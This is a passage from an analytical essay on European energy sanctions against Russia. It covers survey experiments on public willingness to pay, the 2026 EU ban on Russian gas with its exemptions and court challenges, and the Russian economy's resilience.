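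Individual cases can still rule out some simple explanations. In 2022, the year before Robert Fico returned to power, the government gave Ukraine Slovakia's only S-300 air defence system, so it very likely saw Russia as a threat. Yet it too sought an exemption from the oil ban and kept buying Russian gas. Seeing Russia as a serious threat was therefore not enough to make a highly dependent country give up Russian energy, at least at 2022 prices.

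Latvia's case suggests that dependence on Russian gas did not determine a country's choice either. Brian Salter and Kalina Damianova compared Latvia with Hungary, Poland and Germany, which had all relied heavily on Russian gas, and found that each took a different course. According to King's College London's summary of their work, *'Fragmented and uneven' response to invasion threatens green transition* (2025), Latvia broke its energy ties with Russia despite its high dependence and became an "ideological amplifier" of the EU's green agenda. Hungary chose "resistance" and claimed that energy sovereignty included the right to reject EU pressure to diversify. Poland became a "counter-hegemonic leader", challenging Germany's dominance of EU energy policy. It felt that events had proved its warnings right, and it put immediate security ahead of climate goals, partly by returning to coal.

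Salter and Damianova call Germany's response a "passive revolution", in which leaders adapt just enough to keep their authority. German leaders did this by rebranding renewables as "freedom energies". Such labels describe how governments justified their choices better than they explain what the choices cost. Latvia and Hungary are useful to compare because both depended heavily on Russia but responded in opposite ways. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear, however, because Latvia had a pipeline to Lithuania and could use the terminal at Klaipėda. Lithuania's earlier investment had therefore reduced Latvia's costs as well as its own.

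Comparing Hungary before and after its change of government avoids some of these problems, because its geography stayed the same. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election in April 2026 and took office in May, but it did not break with Russia immediately. Tisza had set a 2035 deadline for ending energy dependence on Russia, although analysts told The Kyiv Independent that Hungary could move much faster if it had the political will. In June, Magyar said Hungary could not give up Russian oil and gas completely (Ведомости, *Премьер Венгрии назвал невозможным полный отказ от российских энергоносителей*, 2026).

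DW reported that by November his government had accepted the EU's deadline for gas, which is 30 September 2027, or 1 November for countries that struggle to fill their storage. In December Kapitány said Hungary wanted to be ready "by next November". He said it could import gas by pipeline from every neighbour except Slovenia, and listed Croatia's LNG terminal and a new Romanian field in the Black Sea among possible sources.

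The change makes it hard to argue that geography forced Hungary to keep buying Russian gas. It is weaker evidence that fear of Russia makes governments accept costs, because Tisza also wanted better relations with Brussels, and the ban was already law when Tisza took office. *Hungary to give up Russian gas by fall 2027* (The Insider, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked the new foreign minister, Anita Orbán, whether Hungary expected to keep its access to Russian gas, she cited the EU's deadline.

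## Survey experiments on threat and willingness to pay

Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of fear and cost by comparing governments. Surveys can help because they let researchers change one consideration at a time and see how people in the same country respond. Much of this work took place in Germany in 2022, while politicians were still arguing about an embargo.

The survey experiments mainly used two methods. In a framing experiment, randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of a text and then answer the same question. Because the groups are random, any difference between their average answers comes from the text or from sampling error. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees several policy packages, each with many randomly chosen features, and rates them or chooses between them. Averaging over all the packages shows how much each feature adds to support.

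### Early polls

Ordinary polls early in the war suggested that Germans would accept considerable costs. In a survey for the broadcaster ARD, 68 per cent supported measures against Russia even if these caused bottlenecks in energy supply, and 66 per cent even if energy prices and the cost of living rose (Clean Energy Wire, *Germans support steps against Russia even if they endanger energy supply*). AfD supporters were the only group opposed to measures that disrupted supply. *Sanctions on Russia, Aid to Ukraine, and Energy for Germany* (Boneva, Falk and colleagues, 2022) found that more than two-thirds of Germans would support a halt to Russian energy imports, which their government was refusing to impose.

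Other polls had different results. In the two months before May 2022, one major German polling institute found 55 per cent in favour of a full energy embargo and another found 57 per cent against. Wording affected answers elsewhere in the EU too. Proto Thema reported in June 2022 that a Eurobarometer poll for the European Parliament found broad support for putting values such as freedom and democracy ahead of stable prices, but that this support dwindled when the questions mentioned food and energy.

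By the autumn Russia had stopped the gas, and German bills were rising. Four political scientists surveyed 1,000 Germans between 14 September and 6 October and described the results in Good Authority. About 70 per cent at least slightly supported further sanctions even if food and gas prices rose, and 40 per cent supported them strongly. Only 31 per cent strongly supported sending more weapons, and the same share strongly supported admitting more refugees. The researchers concluded that energy prices affected German opinion less than aversion to military involvement and fatigue with hosting refugees did. But they did not specify how much prices would rise in any of these questions, so the answers show which policies Germans preferred rather than how much they would pay.

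### What changed support for an embargo

Castanho Silva, Wäckerle and Wratil (2022), in *Determinants of Public Opinion Support for a Full Embargo on Russian Energy*, tested the main arguments in the German debate. Between 4 and 14 May, 3,251 Germans read a short text about an immediate embargo on Russian oil, gas and coal, then rated their support from 1 to 5. The text covered up to seven topics, with a randomly chosen message on each. The table shows how much each message changed average support.

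| Message | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of Germans are in favour | 57% are against | +0.18 |
| The economy could suffer catastrophic consequences | No mention | −0.11 |
| GDP could fall by 3%, less than in the pandemic | No mention | +0.02 |
| Prices of other goods would rise too | No mention | +0.05 |
| The government would subsidize households | No mention | −0.01 |
| The war could end within weeks | No mention | +0.08 |
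| The conflict could escalate | No mention | −0.02 |
| Most EU countries are in favour | No mention | +0.01 |
| Most EU countries are in favour and blame Germany | No mention | +0.08 |
| German payments help finance the war | No mention | +0.05 |
| Germany is failing its historic obligation | No mention | +0.05 |
| An embargo could speed up the shift to green energy | No mention | +0.04 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. It is small, at 0.13 standard deviations, but it was enough to turn a minority into a majority because Germans were almost evenly divided, with 52 per cent supporting an embargo across all versions. Castanho Silva and colleagues suggest that when an issue is complex and the outcome uncertain, people treat the majority's view as a clue to what is sensible. Even people who followed the war closely seem to have done this.

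The design may exaggerate how much public opinion mattered compared with the other topics. Each participant read either that most Germans supported the embargo or that most opposed it, so the experiment compared two opposite messages, whereas for most other topics it compared a message with no message. The finding about personal costs is also narrower than it looks, because every version of the text mentioned that heating costs would probably rise. The experiment shows that mentioning further price rises or subsidies made little difference, but it can't show how people would have reacted to an embargo that cost them nothing.

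Economic forecasts did have some effect. Support was about 0.13 points lower among people who read the catastrophic forecast than among those who read the 3 per cent estimate, and the difference was significant. Ministers were issuing warnings much like the catastrophic forecast, so they may have reduced public support for a policy they had already rejected.

Germans were not noticeably influenced by the views of other EU countries, which suggests that they cared about consensus within Germany. However, Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko (2026), in *Enhancing public support for international sanctions*, cite their earlier work in which the make-up of the sanctioning coalition did affect support. The results may differ because a German reader can learn little from the phrase "most EU countries" about who would share the burden.

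### Mistaken beliefs about cost

In April and May 2022, Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko asked 1,152 Germans and 1,117 Poles how much GDP their country would lose in a year from a full embargo on Russian energy. The average guess was 14.2 per cent in Germany and 12.2 per cent in Poland. Guesses were lower, at 9.6 and 7.7 per cent, among people who had first seen normal growth rates for comparison.

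Some respondents then learned that economists expected a loss of about 3 per cent in Germany or 1 per cent in Poland. Their support for an embargo was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who received no estimate. Adding that the pandemic had cost more, or that Russia would lose more, had no further effect.

Other forecasters disputed the 3 per cent figure, but the average German guess was higher than even Krebs's upper estimate, so the public was more pessimistic than almost any forecast.

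If Germans believed the correction, the loss they expected fell by almost four-fifths, but their support rose by less than half a point. Many people's views evidently depended on something other than the cost to the economy.

The researchers also tested whether people would put effort into supporting an embargo. Respondents could complete up to three pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and each page they did accurately earned €0.20 for a group campaigning against Russian oil and gas imports. Those who had learned the lower cost were no more willing to do the task and no more accurate. The sums were tiny and some people may have disliked the campaign groups, so this is weak evidence about larger sacrifices. It does suggest that people may say they support an embargo more readily than they will work for one.

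### Putting a price on support

Political scientists ran a conjoint experiment on support for sanctions with 2,007 German citizens between 14 and 28 July 2022. Respondents first estimated their household's monthly spending on heating, electricity and transport, which averaged just over €300. Each then saw six sanctions packages and used a slider from €0 to €150 to give the largest monthly increase in energy costs at which they would still support each package.

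The average answer was just over €30 a month, or about 10 per cent of energy spending. Across Germany's roughly 41 million households, that is about €15 billion a year. This is close to the €14 billion that a $20 rise in the oil price would have cost the country, but an eighth of Schularick's estimate for an embargo that included gas. The comparison is rough because an embargo would also have reduced wages and profits, which the question did not cover.

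The packages differed in five ways, and the table shows the effect of three of them.

| Change in the package | Change in willingness to pay per month |
|---|---|
| Russian oil imports fall by 50% instead of 10% | +€3.38 |
| Russian oil imports fall by 90% instead of 10% | More than +€6 |
| Governments seize Russian oligarchs' assets | +€4.74 |
| Russian unemployment rises more, and oligarchs lose their assets | +€1.48 |
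| Russian unemployment rises more, and oligarchs keep their assets | −€0.80 |

People were willing to pay only about a fifth more for a package that cut oil imports nine times as much. In the rule set out earlier, a more effective measure has a larger q, so if people mainly wanted to protect Ukraine, the amount they would pay should have risen more steeply. Much of the €30 may instead have been R, the value people placed on acting at all. The large premium for seizing oligarchs' assets also suggests that many wanted to punish those they held responsible, although they may have thought pressure on the elite was more likely to change Russian policy.

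Bills later rose by more than people had said they would accept. The household in the gas price brake example paid €80 a month more, even with government help. Most Germans still supported sanctions, so the amount someone chooses on a survey slider is not a firm limit. But most of the increase came from Russia's cut-off, and by then dropping the sanctions might not have brought the gas back.

In a larger experiment, economic cost affected people's choices less than human suffering and the risk of escalation did. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, in *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, asked 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy to choose between pairs of possible outcomes for Ukraine. The outcomes differed in deaths, territory lost, Ukraine's political independence, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike and the amount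 of Western aid.

The experiment was about aid rather than sanctions, and its costs were low. Military and economic aid each ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of GDP, so the most expensive option cost only 0.4 percentage points more than the cheapest. People might well ignore a difference that small and still object to losing 3 per cent. The result for nuclear risk also complicates the idea that fear makes people more willing to pay. Fear of conquest may make people willing to pay more to resist Russia, but those who fear nuclear escalation may want to avoid provoking it.

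### Whether threat makes people less sensitive to cost

*Economic hardship weakens European support for hard power* (2025) is the best available test of how threat affects people's response to cost. It combines data on local weather and energy prices with the answers of about 75,000 people in 33 European countries to three Eurobarometer surveys, held in June–July 2022, January–February 2023 and May–June 2023. The paper measures economic worry by how respondents rated their national economy on a four-point scale. Its index of support for "hard power" policies averages how far they agreed with sanctions on Russia, military aid to Ukraine and financial aid to Ukraine.

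Comparing worried people with unworried people would be misleading, because someone who dislikes the sanctions may describe the economy as bad for that reason, and someone who distrusts the government may complain about both. The paper therefore uses an instrumental variable, which here is a source of worry unrelated to a person's politics. It combines how cold the respondent's region was during the week before the interview with how fast household energy prices were rising in that country.

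1. The paper measures cold in heating degree days, which count how far the average temperature falls below 18°C. Days warmer than 15°C count as zero.
2. It estimates how worry changes with the combination of cold and energy inflation. It controls for the separate effects of cold and inflation, for lasting differences between regions, and for the date of the survey.
3. It estimates how support for hard power changes with the same combination.
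4. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the effect of worry on support.

On mild days, people in countries with high energy inflation worried more about the economy than people in countries with low energy inflation. This difference shrank on cold days because people in both groups were thinking about heating costs. The table uses the paper's rounded estimates to compare countries one standard deviation above average inflation with countries one standard deviation below it.

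| Average temperature | Heating degree days | Extra worry where inflation is high |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15°C | 0 | 0.14 points |
| 6°C | 12 | 0.07 points |
| −6°C | 24 | None |

If worry reduces support, support should be lower in high-inflation countries on mild days, and this difference should also shrink in the cold. The data follow this pattern. A one-point rise in worry lowers the hard-power index by an estimated 0.48 points on a four-point scale. The estimated drop for sanctions alone is 0.43 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Support for humanitarian aid and accepting refugees barely changes.

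These estimates are for a one-point rise in worry, but weather and prices changed worry far less. A typical change in the instrument moved worry by about 0.03 points, which implies a change in support of less than 0.02 points. The finding is therefore better evidence that worry reduces support than evidence of how far support would fall in a severe crisis.

A cold week might also have changed opinions in other ways, such as by reminding people that Russia had cut off their gas or that Ukrainians were living without heating. Controlling separately for cold removes much of this problem, unless such reminders were stronger where energy prices were rising faster. However, the paper reports similar results with a different instrument, based on how heavily each region relied on gas before the war. It also reports no effect on support for EU trade policy or free movement, which should not depend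 on energy worries, although the instrument was weaker in those tests.

The paper then divides the countries by how threatening they consider Russia. Under the earlier rule, this might matter because people who feel more threatened should have more at stake, so more of them should still support the sanctions as costs rise. Suppose one person thinks the sanctions are worth €100 a month and another thinks they are worth €30. If the expected cost rises from €20 to €40, only the second person stops supporting them.

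The results point in that direction. The table shows how a one-point rise in worry affects the hard-power index in different groups. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups really responded alike.

| Groups compared | Effect in the first group | Effect in the second group | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that see a low or a high threat from Russia | −1.54 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
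| People without or with a college degree | −0.85 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| People on the left or on the right | −0.67 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| People under or over 50 | −0.77 | −0.26 | 0.24 |

The gap is largest when countries are grouped by threat, but it would not normally count as statistically significant (p = 0.13). The estimate for low-threat countries, −1.54, is particularly imprecise because weather and prices predicted worry poorly there. Taken literally, it would move someone who tends to agree with the policies to halfway between tending to disagree and totally disagreeing. A more suitable statistical test still indicates that worry reduced support in these countries, so the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the effect. In high-threat countries, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of almost 0.6 points, a range that includes the European average.

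Like the comparison of governments, this one is between whole countries, so the gap may be due to a stronger political consensus or better access to other fuels rather than to threat. The paper is therefore suggestive evidence that fear makes people less sensitive to cost. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that a frightened public would accept a loss as large as those forecast for a gas embargo.

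### Divisions between and within countries

Oana, Moise and Truchlewski (2025), in *Demand-side constraints on European solidarity for energy sanctions*, examined whether a shared danger from Russia would unite Europeans or the unequal burden of sanctions would divide them. They ran a factorial survey experiment in seven EU countries, in which, as in a conjoint experiment, people judged scenarios with randomly varied features. They found wide agreement on energy sanctions between countries, apart from Hungary, but more potential for conflict within countries, between people with different identities, party loyalties and economic positions.

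Other surveys found deep divisions within countries. In the five countries that Rudolph and colleagues studied, roughly a quarter of people held pro-Western views and showed firm resolve, while another quarter held anti-Western views and were largely indifferent to what happened to Ukraine politically. In the autumn 2022 survey described in Good Authority, 52 per cent of eastern Germans opposed more military aid, compared with 27 per cent of western Germans. A country can therefore appear resolute on average while a large minority is receptive to opposition parties.

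Hungarians were unusually keen to keep buying Russian fuel. In 2023, 48 per cent wanted the EU to reduce its sanctions and only 8 per cent wanted to increase them, according to Pew Research Center's *Poles and Hungarians Differ Over Views of Russia and the U.S.* About three-quarters thought that access to Russian oil and gas was more important than being tough with Russia. These views matched Orbán's policy, but his campaign on household bills may have helped shape them.

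A poll reported by The Budapest Times in January 2026 shows a sharper divide between countries. Across the EU, 45 per cent of citizens opposed a full embargo on Russian energy, and absolute majorities supported one only in Poland, Lithuania and Estonia. All three border Russia, which fits the idea that threat matters, but Latvia and Finland also do and had no such majority. Opposition was strongest in Slovenia, at 68 per cent, and Greece, at 65 per cent. The pollster, Századvég, was close to Orbán's government, which was fighting the EU's ban on Russian gas at the time. The overall level of opposition is therefore somewhat suspect, but the ranking of countries is probably more reliable.

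### Support since 2022

Support for sanctions has declined slowly. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, found support falling gradually in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland up to February 2023, a period that included the worst of the energy crisis. In Germany, 74 per cent still supported the sanctions in the latest survey, although support fell between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to *Studie* (2026), a German news report from November.

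Support for sanctions does not always extend to giving up Russian gas. A third of Germans want cheap Russian gas again as a basis for prosperity, according to Czech Radio's *Třetina Němců chce znovu levný ruský plyn coby základ blahobytu* (2026). Since the 74 per cent who support sanctions and the third who want the gas add up to more than 100 per cent, some Germans apparently want both. The Czech political scientist Lukáš Novotný argued that the demand for Russian gas was helping the AfD, which was then polling at up to 40 per cent in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt.

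### Stated support and real costs

Europeans bore real costs during these years. Bruegel reports that 71 per cent of EU citizens changed their habits at home to save energy. Inflation also led 37 per cent to draw on their savings, with national shares ranging from 16 per cent in Croatia to 58 per cent in Greece. These figures are better evidence of endurance than a poll about hypothetical prices, but people had to pay their bills whatever they thought of the sanctions.

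The German government was more cautious about an embargo than the majority in several polls. This may be partly because majority support depended on how the question was worded and on what people believed other Germans thought. Ministers also had to consider that voters who supported an embargo in May could still blame the government in January if they lost money or jobs.

An embargo would also have hurt towns such as Ludwigshafen far more than most of Germany. Castanho Silva and colleagues cite climate policy research which found that voters in the hardest-hit areas can organize against a measure and punish politicians for it, even if most people elsewhere approve. Residents of such towns carry little weight in a national poll, but their employers and unions were among the most vocal participants in the German debate.

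## The 2026 ban on Russian gas during an energy crisis

The EU banned Russian gas in January 2026, almost four years after Germany had refused to, and expected the ban to cost little. A month later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and energy prices jumped. The EU then had to decide whether to keep the ban while gas was expensive.

### What the law bans and when

EU leaders first promised to end their dependence on Russian energy at Versailles in March 2022. The Commission proposed a legal ban on Russian gas in June 2025, and it became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026). The table shows when each type of import must stop.

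| Type of contract | LNG | Pipeline gas |
|---|---|---|
| Signed on or after 17 June 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Older contracts of up to one year | 25 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Older contracts of more than one year | 1 January 2027 | 30 September 2027 |

The last pipeline deadline moves to 1 November 2027 for any country that might otherwise miss its target for filling storage. Landlocked countries that have lost their original supply route may also use some short-term contracts until then. Pipeline customers get more time because they find it harder to switch suppliers. The oil ban had a similar exemption for landlocked countries, but with no end date.

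Companies can't extend these deadlines much. They may not buy more than their old contracts specify, and most amendments make an old contract count as a new one. Without these rules, Russian suppliers could have used the months before the ban to sell more gas. Customs officials must presume that gas arriving through TurkStream is Russian. For companies that break the ban, each country must set a maximum fine of at least €40 million, 3.5 per cent of worldwide turnover or three times the value of the gas.

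The law also contains an escape clause. If a country faces a sudden and serious threat to its energy supply, and a gas emergency has been formally declared, the Commission may suspend the ban there for up to four weeks at a time. It may renew the suspension only while the emergency lasts, and companies may sign only short-term contracts in the meantime. High prices alone should not be enough to trigger the clause. The clause makes the ban easier to keep, because a country that is running out of gas can get temporary relief without a campaign to repeal the law.

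### Why one government cannot end the ban

A single government can block EU sanctions, and the economic sanctions on Russia also expire every six months unless all 27 governments renew them. The gas ban avoids both problems because it is based on the EU's powers over energy and trade, in Articles 194 and 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Laws of this kind need a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, normally 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The ban passed even though Hungary and Slovakia objected and Bulgaria abstained (High North News, 2026).

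The sanctions lapse unless every government agrees to renew them every six months. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a refusal at each renewal (an invented figure), the sanctions would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the ten renewals in five years, since 0.95 to the power of 10 is about 0.6. The gas ban needs no renewal. To end it, the Commission would have to propose a repeal, and both Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to agree.

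Governments have kept renewing the sanctions, so the risk of collapse may be lower than in the example. But each renewal gives a reluctant government another chance to ask for something in return.

The EU had already banned Russian LNG as a sanction. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU hits banks prison medic and Chinese refineries in Russia sanctions* (2025), governments approved that ban in October 2025 after Slovakia stopped blocking it. The sanction has the same January 2027 deadline for long-term contracts as the new law but does not cover pipeline gas. LNG would stay banned if either measure ended, but only the new law bans pipeline gas. Hungary and Slovakia receive their Russian gas by pipeline, which may be why they accepted the LNG sanction but fought the law.

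Although the gas law needed only a majority vote, Slovakia could still seek help with the law's costs by using its veto to hold up sanctions packages.

### Purchases during the energy shock

The average European gas price rose from about €35 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2026 to €52.87 in March, according to Urgewald's *EU paid an estimated Russia €2.88 billion for Yamal Arctic LNG* (2026). Offshore Energy (2026) reported that Putin suggested on 4 March that Russia might stop supplying Europe before the ban took effect. The EU still went ahead with the first deadline, for new contracts, two weeks later, and with the deadline for older short-term LNG contracts in April.

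These early deadlines had little effect on what Europe bought. Most of its Russian LNG comes from Yamal LNG, an Arctic export plant controlled by the Russian company Novatek, and much of that gas is sold under long-term contracts. *EU Payments for Russian LNG Near €50 Billion as Import Ban Approaches* (Humpert, 2026) collects estimates of the EU's yearly bill.

| Period | Estimated EU payments | Imports covered |
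|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €8.1 billion | All Russian LNG |
| 2024 | €7.3 billion | All Russian LNG |
| 2025 | €7.2 billion | Yamal only |
| January–November 2026 | €10.3 billion | Yamal only |

Urgewald, a German environmental group, puts the total since the invasion at roughly €48 billion, including some imports from just before it. If the other estimates are right, about €15 billion of this is from 2022, when prices peaked.

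Higher prices, rather than a rush for Russian gas, caused most of the increase in spending in 2026. Eleven months of purchases at the 2025 rate would have cost €6.6 billion. The volume going to the EU rose by 6.3 per cent, which would have raised the bill to €7 billion at 2025 prices. Higher prices account for the other €3.3 billion, or almost nine-tenths of the increase.

An earlier EU sanction may have contributed to the higher volume. It had stopped companies from reloading Russian LNG in European ports for shipment to other continents, so more of it may have stayed in Europe. Yamal's deliveries to China, South Korea and Taiwan fell by 18.2 per cent. European companies were also hurrying to fill their storage before winter. Euronews' *EU's Russian LNG bill hits €10bn as import ban looms* (2026) reported that EU ports expected 17 Yamal cargoes in November, up from 10 in October. Some of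 that increase was probably seasonal, because ice makes the direct route to Asia harder in winter.

The buyers with long-term contracts include France's TotalEnergies, Spain's Naturgy and Germany's SEFE, which the German government took over from Gazprom in 2022. They signed before the ban, so their purchases in 2026 are poor evidence of what governments wanted that year. But governments chose to let these contracts run until January 2027, and Novatek's chairman, Leonid Mikhelson, said the company would supply Europe "right up until 11:30 p.m. on December 31". Russia earned more from the contracts than expected.

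### The Greek exemption

The EU weakened one of its restrictions on Russian LNG during the crisis. In a letter dated 1 June, the Commission explained that from January EU companies would be unable to sell Russian LNG even to buyers on other continents, according to MarineLink's *EU Commission Clarifies All Russian LNG Trade Is Banned* (2026). Greece used a veto against this rule, which it could do because the rule came from the sanctions.

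Greece held up the EU's 21st sanctions package until the other governments agreed to an exemption, as Aris (2026) describes in *EU agrees sweeping Russia sanctions after granting Greek LNG carve-out*. It wanted to protect Dynagas, a Greek shipping company that owns about a third of the tankers that can reach Yamal through the ice. These ships cost about $300 million each and can't easily switch to ordinary routes.

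Under the exemption, EU companies with contracts from before the invasion may keep shipping and buying Russian LNG for customers outside the EU until 25 July 2027, in volumes no higher than in 2025. Baird Maritime's *EU compromises on Russian LNG restrictions to pass 21st sanctions package* says the exemption will renew automatically, but the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) says only that it is "subject to renewal". High North News' *EU Softens Russian LNG Sanctions* reports that the Council may extend the exemption by a year at a time after a review. Repeated extensions would let it continue indefinitely.

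Greece argued that a ban on shipping would give the business to Chinese, Japanese or other companies without reducing Russia's income. Japan had made a similar argument for staying in Sakhalin-2. The argument is less convincing for shipping because the tankers are scarce. If Dynagas had withdrawn its ships, Novatek would have struggled to replace them quickly, and Yamal might have exported less. But Dynagas could have sold the ships, which is presumably why the same sanctions package requires EU owners to report sales of LNG tankers.

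The exemption also changes what the import ban costs European companies. Naturgy has promised to buy another €10.95 billion of Russian gas. The law describes the ban as a sovereign act beyond importers' control, which should help companies claim force majeure, a release from a contract that events have made impossible to fulfil. But Naturgy's general counsel, Manuel García Cobaleda, told Reuters that companies must first try to limit the damage, for example by sending the gas elsewhere. Because the exemption lets them do this, they may find it harder to escape their contracts. But they can also recover their money by reselling the gas, and in either case Novatek keeps more of its income.

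Greece gained nothing on imports, which remain banned from 1 January. The transport rules, which needed unanimity, were weakened within months, while the import ban, which a majority had adopted, stayed in place. This is an imperfect test of majority voting, because Greek shipowners cared about transport and had little reason to attack the import ban. One EU diplomat said the other member states had shown solidarity with Greece and expected Greece to return it. If so, more exemptions of this kind may follow.

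### The court challenges

Slovakia had reason to attack the import ban but no veto, so it went to court. Hungary had sued first, on 2 February, according to Agence Europe's *Regulation on move away from Russian gas published in Official Journal* (2026). Slovakia joined that case and filed its own on 24 April, a few weeks before Orbán left office. At the time it was unclear whether Magyar would continue Hungary's case.

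Slovakia's main claim in *Case C-398/26* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) is that the ban is really a sanction, because it cuts trade with one country over a war. In Slovakia's view, the EU should therefore have used Article 215, the treaty article for sanctions. Fico said the decision should therefore have been unanimous, in a statement reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Slovakia takes EU to court over Russia energy phase-out* (2026). Slovakia also argues that the ban disproportionately harms its economy and that the EU failed to give adequate reasons.

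The text of the law supports arguments on both sides. Most of its stated reasons concern Europe's own energy supply, which is an ordinary basis for an energy law. It cites January 2009, when Russia stopped gas flowing through Ukraine, which affected 18 member states and left some without any Russian deliveries for nearly two weeks. It also alleges that Gazprom kept storage sites low before the invasion to drive up prices. But the law also mentions that Russia's gas revenue, still €15 billion from Europe in 2024, could finance the war, and it relies on a national security exception in world trade rules. Slovakia can use both points to argue that the ban is really foreign policy.

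The case threatens the ban on pipeline gas much more than the ban on LNG, because the October 2025 sanction would still keep LNG out. If Slovakia won, the EU would need another legal basis for the pipeline ban, and a new sanction would need Slovakia's own vote. But Fico expected the case to take up to three years, according to TASR's *Fico* (2026), and he wanted the court to suspend the ban in the meantime. A ruling might come in 2029. Without a suspension, Slovakia would have had to find other gas well over a year earlier, so it would have less to gain from winning.

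### Whether the ban will outlast the war

The ban includes no condition that Russia could meet to have it lifted, and the Commission intends to keep it after the war. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said in November that the ban would go ahead regardless of the outcome of the US–Russian peace talks, according to Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of US-led peace talks* (2026). Teraz.sk's *Jørgensen* (2026) notes that Brussels and Washington take different approaches to future energy ties with Moscow.

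The United States and Russia have discussed reviving Nord Stream, one line of which survived the explosions of 2022. Commission officials said in October that the ban would stand however the war ended but did not settle what happens to the pipelines, according to EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (2026). An American investor could therefore buy or repair one, but importing its gas into the EU would still be illegal. The company behind Nord Stream 2 evidently sees the law as an obstacle, since it asked a court in April to annul it, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Nord Stream 2 v Parliament and Council* (2026).

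A permanent ban supports the EU's legal case, because a sanction would normally end once Russia changed its behaviour, while a rule against an unreliable supplier would not. It also gives up some bargaining power, since Russia has less reason to make concessions if they can't win back its gas sales. The ban therefore makes more sense as protection against another cut-off and a way to limit Russia's income than as an attempt to coerce Russia. In the earlier rule, protection from a cut-off is part of R, the benefit the EU gets whether or not the ban helps Ukraine.

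### How much resolve the ban shows

On a sceptical reading, the EU banned Russian gas only once it could do so cheaply. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's imported gas before the invasion and 12 to 13 per cent by the time of the ban. Russia caused much of that fall itself by cutting off supplies in 2022. According to the law, ending the remaining contracts would have a "limited impact on energy prices" and cause no significant economic damage, because other suppliers had enough gas to sell. The January 2026 vote is therefore weak evidence of resolve.

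The more generous reading is based on the EU keeping the ban after rising gas prices increased its expected cost. A rough calculation shows how much keeping it might have cost the EU.

1. The EU bought about 15 million tonnes of LNG from Yamal in 2025, a seventh of its LNG imports, according to Urgewald's *In 2025, EU imports from the Kremlin's flagship Yamal LNG project* (2026). That contains about 225 TWh of energy.
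2. If replacement gas costs €5 more per megawatt-hour, and nobody else's price changes, the EU pays an extra €1.1 billion a year.
3. If the ban instead raises the price of all the gas the EU uses, roughly 3,300 TWh a year, by €5, the extra cost is about €16.5 billion, or €37 per inhabitant.

The higher figure is about a quarter of what the oil ban would have cost if it had raised the world oil price by $20 a barrel. It is probably too high because, as with oil, Russian sales to Asia would free other supplies for Europe. But Yamal's tankers depend on short trips to European ports, and Urgewald's *EU paid an estimated €5.96 billion for Russian Arctic LNG* (2026) argues that longer voyages would force the plant to produce less. Lower output would hurt Russia more and also make LNG scarcer for everyone else.

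The ban could also have survived without every government's continued support. Even if a dozen governments had regretted it in March, it would have stayed in force unless they could persuade the Commission, a qualified majority of member states and Parliament to repeal it. This is a form of what Fearon called tying hands, though much of the constraint here comes from legal procedure rather than the embarrassment and angry voters he described. The ban's survival is therefore better evidence that the EU designed a durable commitment than that each government was willing to pay for it.

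How hard governments tried to escape the ban is better evidence of their resolve, and they don't seem to have tried very hard despite the high prices. Kirk (2026), in *The EU's Russian Gas Ban Is Coming*, warned in late November of "murmurs of rebellion" but could point only to Slovakia's lawsuit and the exemption Greece had won. Hungary, which had once led the opposition, had accepted the pipeline deadline. Unlike in 2022, governments had been given time to prepare, and most now bought little or no Russian gas. Their restraint may reflect resolve, but it may also reflect that few of them expected the ban to hurt them.

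The most expensive deadlines are still ahead. The ban on long-term LNG contracts starts in the middle of winter, and the ban on long-term pipeline contracts starts just before the next one. If the Commission suspends the ban once to prevent a real shortage, that would be weak evidence against the EU's resolve. Repeated suspensions while gas is merely expensive would suggest that governments were willing to give up Russian gas only at the prices they had expected in January 2026.

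## How Russia absorbed the sanctions

The sanctions shrank Russia's economy much less than forecasters expected in the spring of 2022. In *Russia*, a note for the Institute of International Finance, Hilgenstock and Ribakova (2022) predicted that the economy would contract by 15 per cent that year and 3 per cent in 2023, wiping out fifteen years of growth. The World Bank predicted a fall of 11.2 per cent in 2022 (BusinessLive, *Ukraine war to slash GDP by more than 45%, World Bank forecasts*, 2022). BOFIT (2022), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, expected the economy to shrink by 10 per cent and imports to halve.

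The table compares these forecasts with the official Russian figures collected by BOFIT (2026). The last two rows give the October 2026 forecasts of BOFIT and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF forecast comes from Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026).

| Year | Forecast in spring 2022 | Growth, or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −10% to −15% | −1.4% |
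| 2023 | −3% | 4.1% |
| 2024 | | 4.9% |
| 2025 | | 1% |
| 2026 | | About 1% (BOFIT), 0.9% (IMF) |
| 2027 | | About ½% (BOFIT), 0.9% (IMF) |

Russia's economy was almost 3 per cent larger in 2023 than in 2021, whereas Hilgenstock and Ribakova's forecast had implied that it would be about 18 per cent smaller. Growth has since slowed, and the statistics agency put it at 1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Росстат оценил рост ВВП в III квартале на один процент в годовом* (2026).

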